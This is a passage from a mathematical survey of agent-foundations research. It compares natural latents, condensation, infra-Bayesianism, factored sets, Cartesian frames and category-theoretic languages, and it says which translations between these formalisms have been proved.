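The lemma needs a number for ε. A bound like Solomonoff's can provide one, since it limits the predictor's error in bits. A limit theorem implies only that the error will eventually fall below, say, 0.01 bits, so it gives no value of ε for any particular day.

Regret bounds are numerical, but they often don't limit the errors in an agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent in the guessing game believes the noise rate is 0.25 when it is 0.1. Copying the sensor is the best policy at either rate, so the agent has no regret. But its model of the coin and the noise is wrong by about 0.105 bits per round, and the game's rewards give it no incentive to correct the model. A regret bound limits errors in an agent's beliefs only if the reward depends closely enough on those beliefs, as it does when the agent loses −log₂ p bits for each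 outcome, where p is the probability it assigned to that outcome.

Exact theorems fail at the other end of the chain, because a model that estimates probabilities from data will almost never make two variables exactly independent, even if they are independent in the world. A researcher must then decide which dependences are small enough to treat as zero, and the fundamental theorem doesn't provide a threshold. The sensor with unequal error rates shows that a plausible threshold can reverse the conclusion.

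Garrabrant ran into a version of this problem with his own two theories, logical induction and factored sets. After developing logical induction, he considered using its probabilities to infer which mathematical facts come "before" others. Causal graphs were unsuitable because so many mathematical sentences are functions of one another. Factored sets can handle such sentences, but they work worst on approximately uniform distributions. A reasoner will often assign a probability of about 1/2 to each of two unrelated yes-or-no questions it cannot yet answer, which makes the four combined outcomes about equally likely. On any finite day, small errors in the probabilities could determine which order the method infers.

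### Taste, maturity or aims

The difference is partly due to how much earlier work each program could use. Kosoy could draw on decades of work on regret bounds, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues were defining a new kind of reasoner. They say they chose definitions for theoretical clarity over efficiency, and they leave the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence as an open problem. Personal taste does not explain much of the difference, since Garrabrant worked on both the exact theory and the asymptotic one.

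But finite-time methods for markets already existed. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their work as extending a 2012 paper by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock to every sentence in a formal language. In the 2012 market, traders bet on events whose outcomes they soon learn, and the market's predictions have low regret against the best trader at every round. The extension to logic lacks that guarantee, partly because a proof may take arbitrarily long to appear.

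The programs' aims seem to matter more. Garrabrant wanted to define what it means for one variable to come before another, and a definition does not need an error term. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted to show that a computer can reason well under logical uncertainty at all, and a limit theorem can show that. Wentworth and Lorell wanted a result that could apply to concepts in real minds and neural networks, where no condition holds exactly. Kosoy wants guarantees about agents that act, and such an agent can do harm long before any limit.

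Some researchers have changed the kind of result they prove by adding assumptions or narrowing its scope. Richens and Everitt, for example, extended their exact theorem about optimal agents to agents with small regret. Appel and Kosoy's estimator uses bettors much as a logical inductor uses traders, and it has finite-time bounds, but it learns about observed outcomes instead of all of mathematics. The stronger completeness theorem for factored space models is a small step in the same direction, since it requires independence only throughout a small region of distributions, although the independence there must still be exact.

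For logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest choosing a limited domain and a small collection of fast traders, then using a standard method such as gradient descent to find approximately stable prices. The impossibility argument about deadlines would not necessarily apply, because that argument depends on covering every sentence of a theory that can describe arbitrary computations. They present this as an experiment and do not prove a theorem about how quickly such a market would learn.

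## Which translations between the formalisms have been proved?

A translation maps the objects of one formalism to objects of another. It must also preserve the relations that the theorems are about, such as independence or the worst-case value of a bet, so that the theorems carry over. In an equivalence, translations run in both directions and a round trip returns the original object. Legendre–Fenchel duality, which converts between sets of affine measures and rules for valuing payoffs, is an equivalence. An embedding runs in one direction only. For example, every ordinary probability distribution is an infradistribution, but most infradistributions are not probability distributions. An analogy may suggest a theorem but doesn't prove it.

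The best-documented translation between two programs connects natural latents with condensation, a theory of concepts that Sam Eisenstat published in 2025. Eisenstat also co-wrote the paper on factored space models.

### Condensation

Shannon's theory deals with how briefly data can be recorded, while Eisenstat studies how to organise the record so that people can answer questions from it without reading all of it. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the idea with an information desk. Clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A guest may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with at least one of them. The only goal is to minimise the amount of text fetched. If two answers rely on the same facts, those facts should go in one shared notebook, so that the clerk doesn't fetch them twice for a guest who asks both questions.

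In the probabilistic version, the answers are random variables X₁, …, Xₙ and the notebooks are latent variables. There is one latent L_S for each non-empty set S of answers, though many of these latents may be empty. The latents whose sets include i must together determine Xᵢ. The conditioned score of a set of questions A is

score(A) = Σ H(L_S | latents of all larger sets that contain S)

where the sum covers every S that overlaps A. The entropies are conditional because a clerk who fetches a specialised notebook always fetches the more general ones too, and can use them to read it. No score can be lower than H(X_A), the joint entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if its score equals this minimum for every set of questions, and ε-approximate if it never exceeds the minimum by more than ε.

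*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through a small case. A fair coin selects a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen at random, from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. The topic takes one bit, and so does each choice of word.

| Question | Minimum (bits) | Nothing shared | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only |
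|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the fourth column is a perfect condensation. The last column has the right concept, but the concept is listed under too few words, so word 1 needs its own copy.

Eisenstat's agreement theorem compares two perfect condensations of the same variables. For any set S, L_S and the latents of all larger sets that contain S form a bundle. The bundle from one condensation determines the corresponding bundle from the other, though individual latents may differ. In Kirchner's example, the notebook for word 1 could hold the whole word instead of the one-bit choice without changing the score, because someone who knows the topic learns only one bit from the word. A more general version covers imperfect condensations, with a bound that depends on how hard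 the latents are to recover from the observations and how far they depart from the required independences. The bound for natural latents depends on the same two factors.

Many distributions have no perfect condensation. In a perfect condensation, each latent can be recovered from any single variable in its set. With the coin, the noise bit and the sensor reading as the three variables, every pair can take all four combinations of values, so any latent recoverable from each variable in a pair on its own must be constant. All the shared notebooks must therefore be empty, and answering all three questions takes 2.275 bits instead of the minimum of 1.350. Demski's *Condensation* traces such failures to negative interaction information, which arises when learning one variable makes others more dependent, as the reading does for the coin and the noise bit.

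Demski also finds some of the assumptions hard to justify except by the results they produce. If guests could ask only one question at a time, the clerks could keep a separate notebook for each answer and share nothing. The theory also does not account for the computation needed to get an answer from the notebooks.

### From natural latents to condensation and back

Eisenstat acknowledges that the paper's motivation resembles Wentworth and Lorell's. Nobody had compared the theories mathematically until March 2026, when researchers proved results in both directions. Two observables are enough to show how the proofs work.

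Let L be a natural latent over X₁ and X₂. To build a condensation, use L as the shared latent L₁₂, and use the observables themselves as L₁ and L₂. The scores are

score(1) = H(L) + H(X₁ | L) = H(X₁) + H(L | X₁)

score(1, 2) = H(L) + H(X₁ | L) + H(X₂ | L) = H(X₁, X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | L) + H(L | X₁, X₂)

In the first line, the excess over the minimum equals the redundancy error for X₁. In the second, it equals the mediation error plus the uncertainty about L that remains after seeing both observables. That remaining uncertainty is no larger than either redundancy error. So if each of the natural latent's errors is at most ε, the condensation's excess is at most 2ε. The same construction gives the 2ε bound for any number of observables.

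In the other direction, the proof takes any ε-approximate condensation of X₁ and X₂ and keeps only the shared latent, L₁₂. L₁₂ and L₁ together determine X₁, so the excess in score(1) equals the uncertainty about both latents after seeing X₁, which is at least the uncertainty about L₁₂ alone. A similar argument bounds the mediation error by the excess in score(1, 2), so L₁₂ is a natural latent with errors of at most ε.

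Here is the excess for the coin and the sensor, with two choices of shared latent.

| Shared latent | Asked about the coin (bits) | Asked about the reading (bits) | Asked about both (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0.456 |
| What the coin shows | 0 | 0.425 | 0 |

These are the errors that the same latents have in Wentworth and Lorell's theory.

With three or more observables, condensation is more general than natural latents. Suppose the first two words in Kirchner's example are also printed in the same randomly chosen colour, while the third is always black. A perfect condensation puts the colour in a latent shared by only the first two words. No exact natural latent covers all three words, because it would have to include the colour to explain the dependence between the first two, and the colour can't be inferred from the third word. In Wentworth and Lorell's example of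 "human", condensation can likewise give each family its own latent.

A condensation still yields a weak natural latent for any group of observables. This latent is the bundle of all the condensation's latents that contribute to at least two observables in the group. If the condensation is ε-approximate, the bundle mediates between the group's observables with an error of at most ε, and it can be recovered to within ε from those observables with any one left out. In the coloured example, any two words reveal both the topic and the colour. The bundle is also approximately an ordinary natural latent if the latents that contribute to only part of the group contain almost none of the shared information.

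The agreement theorem for two exact natural latents follows from Eisenstat's theorem as a special case. The construction above turns each latent into a perfect condensation, and Eisenstat's theorem is then applied to the set of all observables. No larger set of observables exists, so each bundle contains only the original latent, and each latent determines the other. This derivation doesn't cover all of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which also allows errors and applies when Bob's latent mediates but isn't redundant.

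These proofs use only standard identities about entropy, because both theories describe concepts as random variables and measure errors in bits. They connect two definitions within one kind of mathematics, so they are little evidence of how hard it would be to connect, for example, entropies with partitions. They do show that different philosophical aims can lead to closely related theorems. According to Demski's *Condensation*, Eisenstat thinks that Wentworth's theory relies too heavily on there being an objectively correct way to represent the world. Demski points out that Eisenstat's own mathematics does not reflect this view, since it too gives conditions for a correct set of latents.

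### Concepts that need many observations

Both theories have trouble with the bias of a die, because one roll reveals little about it. Wentworth and Lorell deal with this by grouping rolls into large batches. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) instead proposes "almost perfect condensation", which requires a latent to be recoverable only from sufficiently many of the observations it contributes to. This condition also limits the number of latents and requires them to be nearly independent in the appropriate sense. In one of Eisenstat's examples, each observation is the sum of the rolls of two different biased dice, and the latents include the biases of all the dice.

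If two such condensations also keep the sets of observations behind different latents sufficiently distinct, Eisenstat expects their latents to match one to one. Otherwise, a small group of latents from one condensation should determine each latent from the other. He describes the argument but does not give a full proof.

*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) answered much of the open question of how these conditions relate to the conditioned score. A low excess score implies the conditions on recovery and independence, but not the limit on the number of latents. The converse needs a stronger recovery condition, because the excess can be large even if a thousand rolls of a die would determine its bias almost exactly. When asked about a single roll, the clerk has to fetch everything known about the bias, most of which that roll does not reveal.

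Kirchner used the conditioned score to compare methods for extracting features from language models, but did not test whether two good condensations of real data agree.

### Four ways to write an infra-Bayesian hypothesis

Infra-Bayesianism also needs translations between its own kinds of hypothesis. A first-person hypothesis has a separate input for the agent's choices, while a third-person hypothesis describes the world without such an input. Either kind can be static, covering all of time at once, or dynamic, describing one step at a time. In the table, "belief" means an infradistribution or a closely related object.

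| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Third-person | A belief about complete histories | A belief about the first state, and a rule for what follows each state |
| First-person | For each policy, a belief about interaction histories | A belief about the first state, and a rule for what follows each state and action |

Applying a dynamic model's rule repeatedly gives a static model. The reverse translation adds to the first state a hidden "destiny" that fixes everything to come, then reveals it one step at a time. This puts all the uncertainty at the start, and nobody has given a general method for recovering a more informative rule.

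Updating a third-person hypothesis on the agent having a particular policy gives a first-person hypothesis about what follows from that policy. The reverse translation combines the first-person hypothesis with Knightian uncertainty about the policy. For suitable choices of state, theorems show that different sequences of translations between the same two formalisms give the same result.

A third-person hypothesis must leave the agent's choice open, or the translation can distort it. Suppose the agent in the guessing game ignores the sensor, and a hypothesis predicts that it will say heads with probability 0.99. The update treats a contradicted prediction as the best possible outcome, worth 1, so the two options are now worth

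heads: 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 = 0.703

tails: 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 = 0.993

The agent says tails only because the hypothesis assigned it a low probability. The solution is a credal set that includes one distribution in which the agent certainly says heads and another in which it certainly says tails. Heads then guarantees 0.7 and tails 0.3, which are the correct values.

How much a translation preserves also depends on how the world responds to the agent. Outcomes depend only on the agent's actions in a causal hypothesis, but may depend on its policy in any way in an acausal one. In a pseudocausal hypothesis, which lies between the two, the policy matters only by making some histories contradictory. The form of the Nirvana trick that adds one state with the maximum reward turns any pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one and preserves the value of every policy.

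Turning an acausal hypothesis into a pseudocausal one can remove most of the difference in value between policies, because it allows predictors to make mistakes. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues someone from the desert only after predicting that they will pay in the city. Suppose the driver is right 99% of the time, and the traveller values death at 0, surviving and paying at 0.4, and surviving without paying at 0.5. In the acausal version, a policy of paying is worth 0.396 and refusing is worth 0.005. After the translation, if contradicting the prediction is worth 1, paying is worth only 0.01. In the worst case, the driver wrongly predicts a refusal, and the traveller has only a 1% chance of surviving to contradict that prediction. Refusing is still worth 0.005, so paying remains the better policy, but its advantage falls from 0.391 to 0.005.

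The translation preserves expected values if any misprediction with large effects also has a large enough chance of being exposed. Assigning contradictions a higher value relaxes this condition, and a value of 100 restores the hitchhiker's original figures. But the higher value also gives the agent a stronger incentive to do whatever a hypothesis assigns low probability.

The states in these theorems consist of policies, actions and observations. They do not include a physical world in which someone would first have to identify the agent, so translating a description of physics into the agent's point of view remains an open problem. Diffractor and Vanessa no longer recommend their original sequence as an introduction, partly because its notation is obsolete.

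### Ordinary probability as a special case

The reduction of infra-Bayesianism to ordinary probability has a short proof. The minimal points of an infradistribution are those left after removing every point that equals another member plus something that never lowers a payoff's value. Suppose there is only one, (λμ, b). Then every payoff f has the value

E(f) = λ E_μ[f] + b

Normalisation requires a payoff of 0 to be worth 0, so b = 0, and a payoff of 1 to be worth 1, so λ = 1. Only the probability distribution μ remains. If every hypothesis in a classical mixture reduces to a single probability distribution in this way, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

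Any theorem about all infradistributions therefore applies to ordinary Bayesians. Extending a theorem about probability distributions to infradistributions requires a new proof, because the original may rely on the additivity of expected values, which lower expectations lack.

### Pairs without a general translation

No one appears to have published a proved translation between infra-Bayesianism and natural latents. A crude combination is possible, because Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies separately to each distribution in a credal set. If the noise rate could be anything from 0 to 0.4 and the latent is "what the coin shows", the redundancy error for the reading ranges from 0 to 0.857 bits. The coin has only 0.881 bits of entropy, so the worst-case guarantee is almost useless. Infra-Bayesianism has a generalisation of entropy that might be a better starting point.

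Convexity is an obstacle to translating between infra-Bayesianism and factored sets. In one distribution, the coin and the noise bit are always 0, and in another they are always 1. Both variables are constant within each distribution and therefore independent, so a factored set with factors X and N allows both distributions. Because credal sets are convex, one that contains both distributions must also contain their average, in which the coin and the noise bit always match. Adding the average is harmless under maximin, but it removes the independence that factored sets rely on. A translation would have to record that independence separately.

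Causal graphs have a closer, though informal, counterpart in infra-Bayesianism. A causal hypothesis can be a belief about deterministic environments, each of which fixes how the world would respond to every action, much as potential outcomes do. But suppose an agent chooses 0 or 1 and then sees 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever it chose. The environment could be an equal mixture of one that always shows 0 and one that always shows 1, or of one that copies the action and one that shows its opposite. Both mixtures give the agent's observations the same probabilities, so they are the same hypothesis in infra-Bayesianism. They differ as structural causal models, because a different action on the same occasion would have left the observation unchanged in the first mixture but reversed it in the second.

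*Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, lists natural latents, condensation and factored space models under one agenda. No general theorem connects natural latents with factored sets, but condensation links them in a special case. If a perfect condensation has independent latents, they can serve as the factors. The factor history of each observable then consists of the non-constant latents that contribute to it. In Kirchner's original example, word 1 has the history {topic, choice 1} and word 2 has {topic, choice 2}. Both histories contain the topic, so the words are not orthogonal, but they become orthogonal given the topic.

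This does not extend to all factored sets. The coin, noise bit and reading fit a factored set with factors X and N, but they have neither a perfect condensation nor an exact natural latent. A natural latent must be visible in each variable separately, so it cannot represent information that appears only when variables are combined, as a factored set can.

| Pair | Relation | Status |
|---|---|---|
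| Natural latents and condensation | Each yields the other for two observables; condensation is more general for three or more | Proved, with error bounds |
| Low conditioned score and almost perfect condensation | A low score implies the recovery and independence conditions | Proved; the converse needs a stronger condition |
| First-person and third-person, static and dynamic infra-Bayesian hypotheses | Equivalence for suitable states and hypotheses | Proved |
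| Pseudocausal and causal hypotheses | Embedding, using one extra state | Proved |
| Acausal and pseudocausal hypotheses | Translation that can change the values of policies | Proved to preserve values under a condition on mispredictions |
| Ordinary probability and infra-Bayesianism | Embedding | Proved |
| AIXI and credal sets | Same values for policies when missing probability means ignorance | Proved if 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative |
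| Causal graphs and factored spaces | Embedding | Proved for d-separation and causal order |
| Cartesian frames and factored sets | Correspondence for two factors | Informal remark |
| Infra-Bayesianism and natural latents | Agreement theorem applies to each distribution separately | No general translation found |
| Infra-Bayesianism and factored sets | Convexity can remove independence | No translation found |
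| Infra-Bayesianism and causal graphs | Deterministic environments resemble potential outcomes | Analogy only |
| Factored sets and natural latents | Link through condensations with independent latents | Special case only |

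## Could category theory or Chu spaces serve as a common language?

A proved translation connects only two formalisms, and five programs make ten pairs. Translating each program once into a shared language would save work, and category theory is the usual candidate.

A category consists of objects and morphisms from one object to another. When one morphism ends at the object where another begins, the two compose into a third. For example, the objects can be sets and the morphisms functions, or the objects can be sets of outcomes and the morphisms random processes. Mathematicians can define a construction, such as a product, using only the morphisms into and out of it, so the same definition applies in every category. A functor translates one category into another by sending objects to objects and morphisms to morphisms. Composing morphisms before or after the translation gives the same result,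 so an argument that uses only composition still holds after the translation.

### Cartesian frames as Chu spaces

Cartesian frames, the tables of an agent's and an environment's options, already form a category. Garrabrant lists Hutter's model of an agent, Pearl's theory of causality and game theory as their conceptual sources, but mathematicians knew the objects as Chu spaces. A Chu space over a set W consists of two sets, A and E, and a function that assigns an element a · e of W to each pair (a, e). In a Cartesian frame, A contains the agent's options, E the environment's options, and W the possible worlds.

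In the guessing game without a sensor, the frame has two rows and two columns. Each cell gives the coin's face and then the guess.

| Agent's option | Coin shows heads | Coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Say heads | 11 | 01 |
| Say tails | 10 | 00 |

A morphism from a frame (A, E, ·) to a frame (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions that run in opposite directions. The function g goes from A to B, h goes from F back to E, and they satisfy

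a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for all a in A and f in F

The first agent can then play the second agent's game. When it would have played a in its own game, it plays g(a) instead, and the resulting world is one that a could have produced. Garrabrant takes a morphism to mean that the second agent is at least as strong as the first. For example, there is a morphism from the frame above to the frame of an agent that sees the coin before it guesses. The morphism sends "say heads" to "always say heads" and "say tails" to "always say tails", and leaves the columns unchanged. There is no morphism back, because the agent that sees the coin can guarantee a correct guess and the other agent cannot.

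Two frames are equivalent if they become identical, up to relabelling, once someone deletes duplicate rows and columns. The four-by-four frame for the game with the sensor reduces to the one above in three steps:

1. Drop the sensor's reading from the description of each world, so that 111 and 101 both become 11. This step is a functor from frames over detailed worlds to frames over coarser ones.
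2. Restrict the agent to always saying heads or always saying tails. Both "heads" columns now contain 11 and 10, and both "tails" columns contain 01 and 00.
3. Delete the duplicate columns.

The first step loses information. In the detailed frame, an agent with all four options could observe the reading, but the coarser worlds don't include a reading. The rows for copying the sensor and for saying the opposite remain, but nothing in the coarser worlds explains them.

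### Sums, products and what an agent can observe

Suppose we split the two-by-two frame into two games, one for each column. In one game, the coin always shows heads and the agent picks 11 or 10. In the other, the coin always shows tails and the agent picks 01 or 00. We can combine these games in two basic ways.

In the sum, written ⊕, the agent chooses which game to play, and the environment must have an option ready for each game. The result has one column and four rows (11, 10, 01 and 00), so the agent picks the coin's face as well as its guess.

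In the product, written &, the environment chooses the game and the agent must have an option ready for each.

| Agent's pair of options | Coin shows heads | Coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 11 | 01 |
| Heads, tails | 11 | 00 |
| Tails, heads | 10 | 01 |
| Tails, tails | 10 | 00 |

This is the frame of the agent that sees the coin. Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, proves that in general an agent can observe whether a fact S holds exactly when its frame is equivalent to a product of two frames, one in which S is true in every world and one in which S is false in every world. This condition agrees with the earlier definition, which required a row for every conditional policy.

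Control, which requires one row entirely inside S and another entirely outside it, has a similar description. Let 1_S be the frame in which the agent has only one option and the environment can pick any world in S. An agent can ensure S exactly when there is a morphism from 1_S to its frame, and it controls S exactly when there is a morphism to its frame from the sum of 1_S and the corresponding frame for "not S". In the two-by-two frame, the agent controls which face it names and observes nothing about the coin. In the product, it also controls whether the guess is right.

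No agent can control what it observes, provided that the environment has at least one option. If S is observable, each column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it. If S is also controllable, one row lies entirely inside S and another entirely outside it, so every column has entries both inside and outside S, which is a contradiction. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* acknowledges the odd consequence that an agent that can bring about any world observes nothing, while a bystander with one option observes everything. "Observe" here means only that the agent can make its choice depend on whether the fact holds.

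Frames also describe agents that are parts of other agents. Let ⊥ be the frame in which the agent picks the world. C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ equals a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥. One kind of subagent has committed to fewer options, and another is a member of a team whose other members count as part of its environment. Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that every subagent is a member of a team that has made a commitment, if trivial teams and trivial commitments are allowed.

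### From frames to factored sets

Garrabrant finished the theory of frames in 2020 but was dissatisfied with it. In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), he explains that he had wanted to derive things that other theories assume, but his definition of a frame already required the agent's and environment's options to form a product, A × E, in which either can vary independently of the other. Asking what makes a set a product led him to the orthogonality relation of factored sets.

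In a factored set that matches a frame, the set of outcomes is A × E. In *Finite Factored Sets LW transcript with running commentary*, Garrabrant corrects a reader who had matched the set of outcomes with W. W corresponds to the set of worlds that an observer can tell apart, which may be smaller than A × E.

The subagents of Cartesian frames also have a counterpart in factored sets. If partitions C and D represent the choices of a player and a team, the player is a subagent when C is orthogonal to the world given D. Anyone who knows what the team did then learns nothing more about the world from the player's private deliberations. This relation is symmetric between C and the world, unlike the original, and Garrabrant suspects that the translation loses something. He also said that factored sets had left him slightly more confused about how to define an agent. MIRI's slides list a successor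 to Cartesian frames as a possible application of factored sets, so he had not yet replaced everything that frames could do.

Others have made some use of frames. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) gives the table an extra dimension for each additional agent and defines a probabilistic form of control.

### Markov categories

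Chu spaces contain probabilities only if someone puts them in the cells, so Markov categories are a more promising language for theories about random variables. In the simplest example, the objects are finite sets and the morphisms are tables of conditional probabilities. The coin is a morphism from a one-element set, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The sensor is a morphism from the coin to the reading, with probability 0.9 of reading correctly. Composing the two morphisms multiplies their matrices and gives a reading of 1 with probability 0.66.

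A Markov category also has operations that copy and delete values. Tobias Fritz, in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels, conditional independence and theorems on sufficient statistics* (2019), used these operations to define much of probability theory without numbers. Here are two of the definitions:

- A morphism is deterministic if running it once and copying the output is the same as copying the input and running it on each copy. The sensor fails this test. Two copies of one reading always agree, but two separate readings of the same coin agree with probability 0.82.
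- X and Y are independent given A if one can produce them by copying A and generating each from its own copy. Two sensors that read the same coin meet this condition.

The same definitions apply when a table records only which outputs are possible. *Partializations of Markov categories* (2025) includes the category of such tables among its examples. Two variables are then independent if every combination of their possible values can occur. By this standard, the noise bit and the reading are independent, although they are statistically dependent with the 0.7 coin.

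Factored sets already use this possibility version of independence. Garrabrant's definition of a conditional factor history requires that an event not link the factors in the history to the others. Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, explains the condition in nearly these terms, as requiring the outcomes with positive probability to form a rectangle.

Some Markov categories also have conditionals, which split any joint process into one that produces the first output and another that produces the second given the first. Bayes' rule depends on such a split, and *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) builds on it to express evidential decision theory. *Category Theory in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that independence does not require conditionals. This matters for infra-Bayesianism because the corresponding splitting theorem fails there.

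### Credal sets and the order of events

Credal sets don't fit into a Markov category in the obvious way. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and checks a switch whose setting is completely unknown. If the switch is on, a light turns red. If the switch is off, the light turns green after heads and blue after tails. A bet pays 1 on green, 1/2 on red and 0 on blue.

The light is always red when its switch is on, and green or blue with equal probability when it is off. If the same switch controls the light after heads and after tails, the bet is worth exactly 1/2. If heads and tails have separate switches, the worst settings are on after heads, which gives red, and off after tails, which gives blue half the time, so the bet guarantees only 1/4.

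*Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) shows that two reasonable rules would make these situations identical. The first allows independent steps to happen in either order, and the second allows a step that occurs in both branches of a choice to move in front of the choice. Together they let us move the single switch past the coin into the two branches, rename it in one branch, and move both switches back out. The standard way of composing credal sets avoids the contradiction by giving up the first rule, so consulting the switch before the coin guarantees 1/2, while consulting it afterwards guarantees 1/4.

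Liell-Cock and Staton solve the problem by naming each unknown choice, so that two branches share a switch only if they use the same name. Each morphism records the choices it depends on. They prove that composition in this system never produces a wider credal set than standard composition, and it sometimes produces a narrower one. They also prove that adding any further equations to the system would either treat different credal sets as equal or break its rules of composition.

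This helps anyone who builds a credal set out of parts, because a maximin agent becomes overly cautious when the set is wider than necessary. Liell-Cock and Staton mention infra-Bayesianism as an application of imprecise probability, but their system describes ordinary credal sets in a deliberately small language, without the scales and offsets that an infradistribution needs for updating.

### Infra-Bayesian logic

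Kosoy proposed a logic for describing infra-Bayesian hypotheses. One purpose was to measure the description length of a hypothesis, which would allow an infra-Bayesian version of AIXI with a simplicity prior. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* sets out the categorical requirements and tries to find a category that meets them.

A statement in this logic stands for a closed convex set of measures, each with a total weight of at most 1. If the set contains a measure, it also contains every smaller one. "And" is the intersection of two sets, and "or" is the convex hull of their union. Unlike in ordinary logic, "and" does not distribute over "or". For a coin, "fair, and heads or tails" is the same as "fair", but "fair and heads, or fair and tails" contains only measures with a total weight of 1/2 or less.

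The higher-order version would also allow statements about statements, which requires the logical operations to be morphisms of the category. The natural candidate uses compact spaces and continuous functions, but "and" is not continuous. For example, the statement "the quantity is exactly 1/n" approaches "the quantity is exactly 0" as n grows. The conjunction of the two is a contradiction for every n, but when the first statement is replaced by its limit, the conjunction is "the quantity is exactly 0".

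*Infra-Bayesian Logic* tries several repairs:

- Allowing discontinuous functions makes "and" acceptable, but translating a statement back through two functions in turn can then differ from translating it back through their composition.
- Requiring only semicontinuity, a weaker form of continuity, runs into the same problem.
- Enlarging each set to include measures on nearby points makes "and" continuous. It can still magnify distances, and repeated magnification has no fixed limit. A category that permits only functions that never magnify distances excludes "and", while one that permits more magnification again breaks composition.

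None of these repairs works, and it is unclear whether the obstacle is technical or more fundamental. The first-order version on finite sets does work and can describe the article's examples of environments with hidden states. An agent could use it to weigh simple hypotheses of that kind, but not to reason about its own beliefs in the same language.

### Categorical systems theory

Categorical systems theory describes how to compose systems into larger ones. Each system has an interface, such as a sensor's input and output, and a diagram shows how the systems connect. Theorems in the field state when the behaviour of the whole follows from the behaviour of the parts and their connections.

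ARIA, a British government research funder, has supported work of this kind through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme aims to have an AI system prove that its output meets a specification, relative to a mathematical model of the world. Many people would have to contribute to a model of an electricity grid, for example, and they might describe its parts in different formalisms. A rule for combining those parts would be a common language in a practical sense, but it would not turn a regret bound into a theorem about latent variables, because knowing how two models connect does not determine what counts as a good result in either.

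### Does generality add anything?

Sceptics object that a language general enough for everything says little about anything. Chu spaces are vulnerable to this objection, since any table is a Chu space. For instance, we could list the members of a credal set as rows and payoffs as columns, and put expected values in the cells. A function k from one set of outcomes to another then gives a morphism. It pushes each distribution μ forward to a distribution kμ and pulls each payoff f back to f∘k, and the condition on morphisms becomes

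E_μ[f∘k] = E_kμ[f]

which is true of expected values in general. Credal sets and Cartesian frames are therefore both Chu spaces, but infra-Bayesianism gains nothing from this description, because maximin is not part of it. The description even has the wrong notion of equivalence. Adding the average of two distributions never changes a worst case, yet it adds a row that duplicates no other, so the two tables are not equivalent as Chu spaces. A researcher would have to add the right equivalence by hand.

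The record of Cartesian frames partly supports the sceptics. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* says its mathematics is mostly standard facts about Chu spaces, to which Garrabrant adds an interpretation in terms of agents. The Alignment Newsletter presented frames as a way of thinking about agency and told readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network. Garrabrant later used category theory to prove a slightly stronger version of his theorem that control and observation are incompatible, but the only additional case it covers is a frame with no rows and no columns.

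Abstraction didn't prevent mistakes either. Garrabrant originally claimed it was trivial that the agent of a sum controls only what one of the two original agents controls, but Ramana Kumar found a counterexample. If one agent can guarantee x but not y, and the other can guarantee y but not x, neither controls which of the two happens, but an agent that can choose between their roles controls this.

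Defenders of category theory reply that it shows which assumptions a proof uses. The agreement theorem for natural latents is a good test of this claim. Wentworth and Lorell prove it with entropies, but the exact version holds in any Markov category. Suppose L mediates between X1 and X2, each of which determines M. If we copy L, generate X1 from one copy and X2 from the other, and compute M from each, the two results always match. So generating M separately from two copies of L is the same as generating it once and copying the result. By definition, M is then a deterministic function of L, except perhaps at values of L that never occur.

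The proof does not use numbers, so the theorem also holds for two agents who agree only on what is possible. This extension is new but weak, because the only quantity determined both by a coin and by a sensor that errs in both directions is still a constant.

The fundamental theorem of factored sets divides differently. If two variables depend on separate independent factors, they are independent in any Markov category. To prove the converse, Garrabrant gives each event a polynomial, with a variable for each part of each factor. For the set of all four outcomes of the coin and the noise bit, the polynomial is

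x₁n₀ + x₁n₁ + x₀n₀ + x₀n₁ = (x₁ + x₀)(n₁ + n₀)

and the factorisation shows that nothing links the coin to the noise. For the event that the sensor reads 1, the polynomial is x₁n₀ + x₀n₁, which does not factor. The proof relies on the fact that an irreducible polynomial that divides a product must divide one of the terms, and the axioms of a Markov category do not provide this. Mayer's extension of the theorem uses measure theory instead.

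The defenders' reply is therefore sound, but it applies mainly to exact results. The axioms of a Markov category specify when two morphisms are equal but not how far apart they are, so they cannot express the approximate agreement theorem, which is the version Wentworth and Lorell need for real minds. One could add a distance between morphisms, but Wentworth and Lorell would need KL divergence, while Kosoy and Appel would need a distance that fits their weak topology.

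## Who can check the proofs?

Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in KL divergence because errors measured this way add up neatly. But KL divergence does not behave like an ordinary distance, and their 2025 attempt to get around this produced a false proof that stood for about eight weeks.

### A bounty, a proof and a flaw

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is roughly as good. Stochastic latents, which may contain irrelevant noise, are easier to test for in data, but deterministic latents give a cleaner guarantee of translation. The theorem would let a researcher look for a stochastic latent and then reason about a deterministic one.

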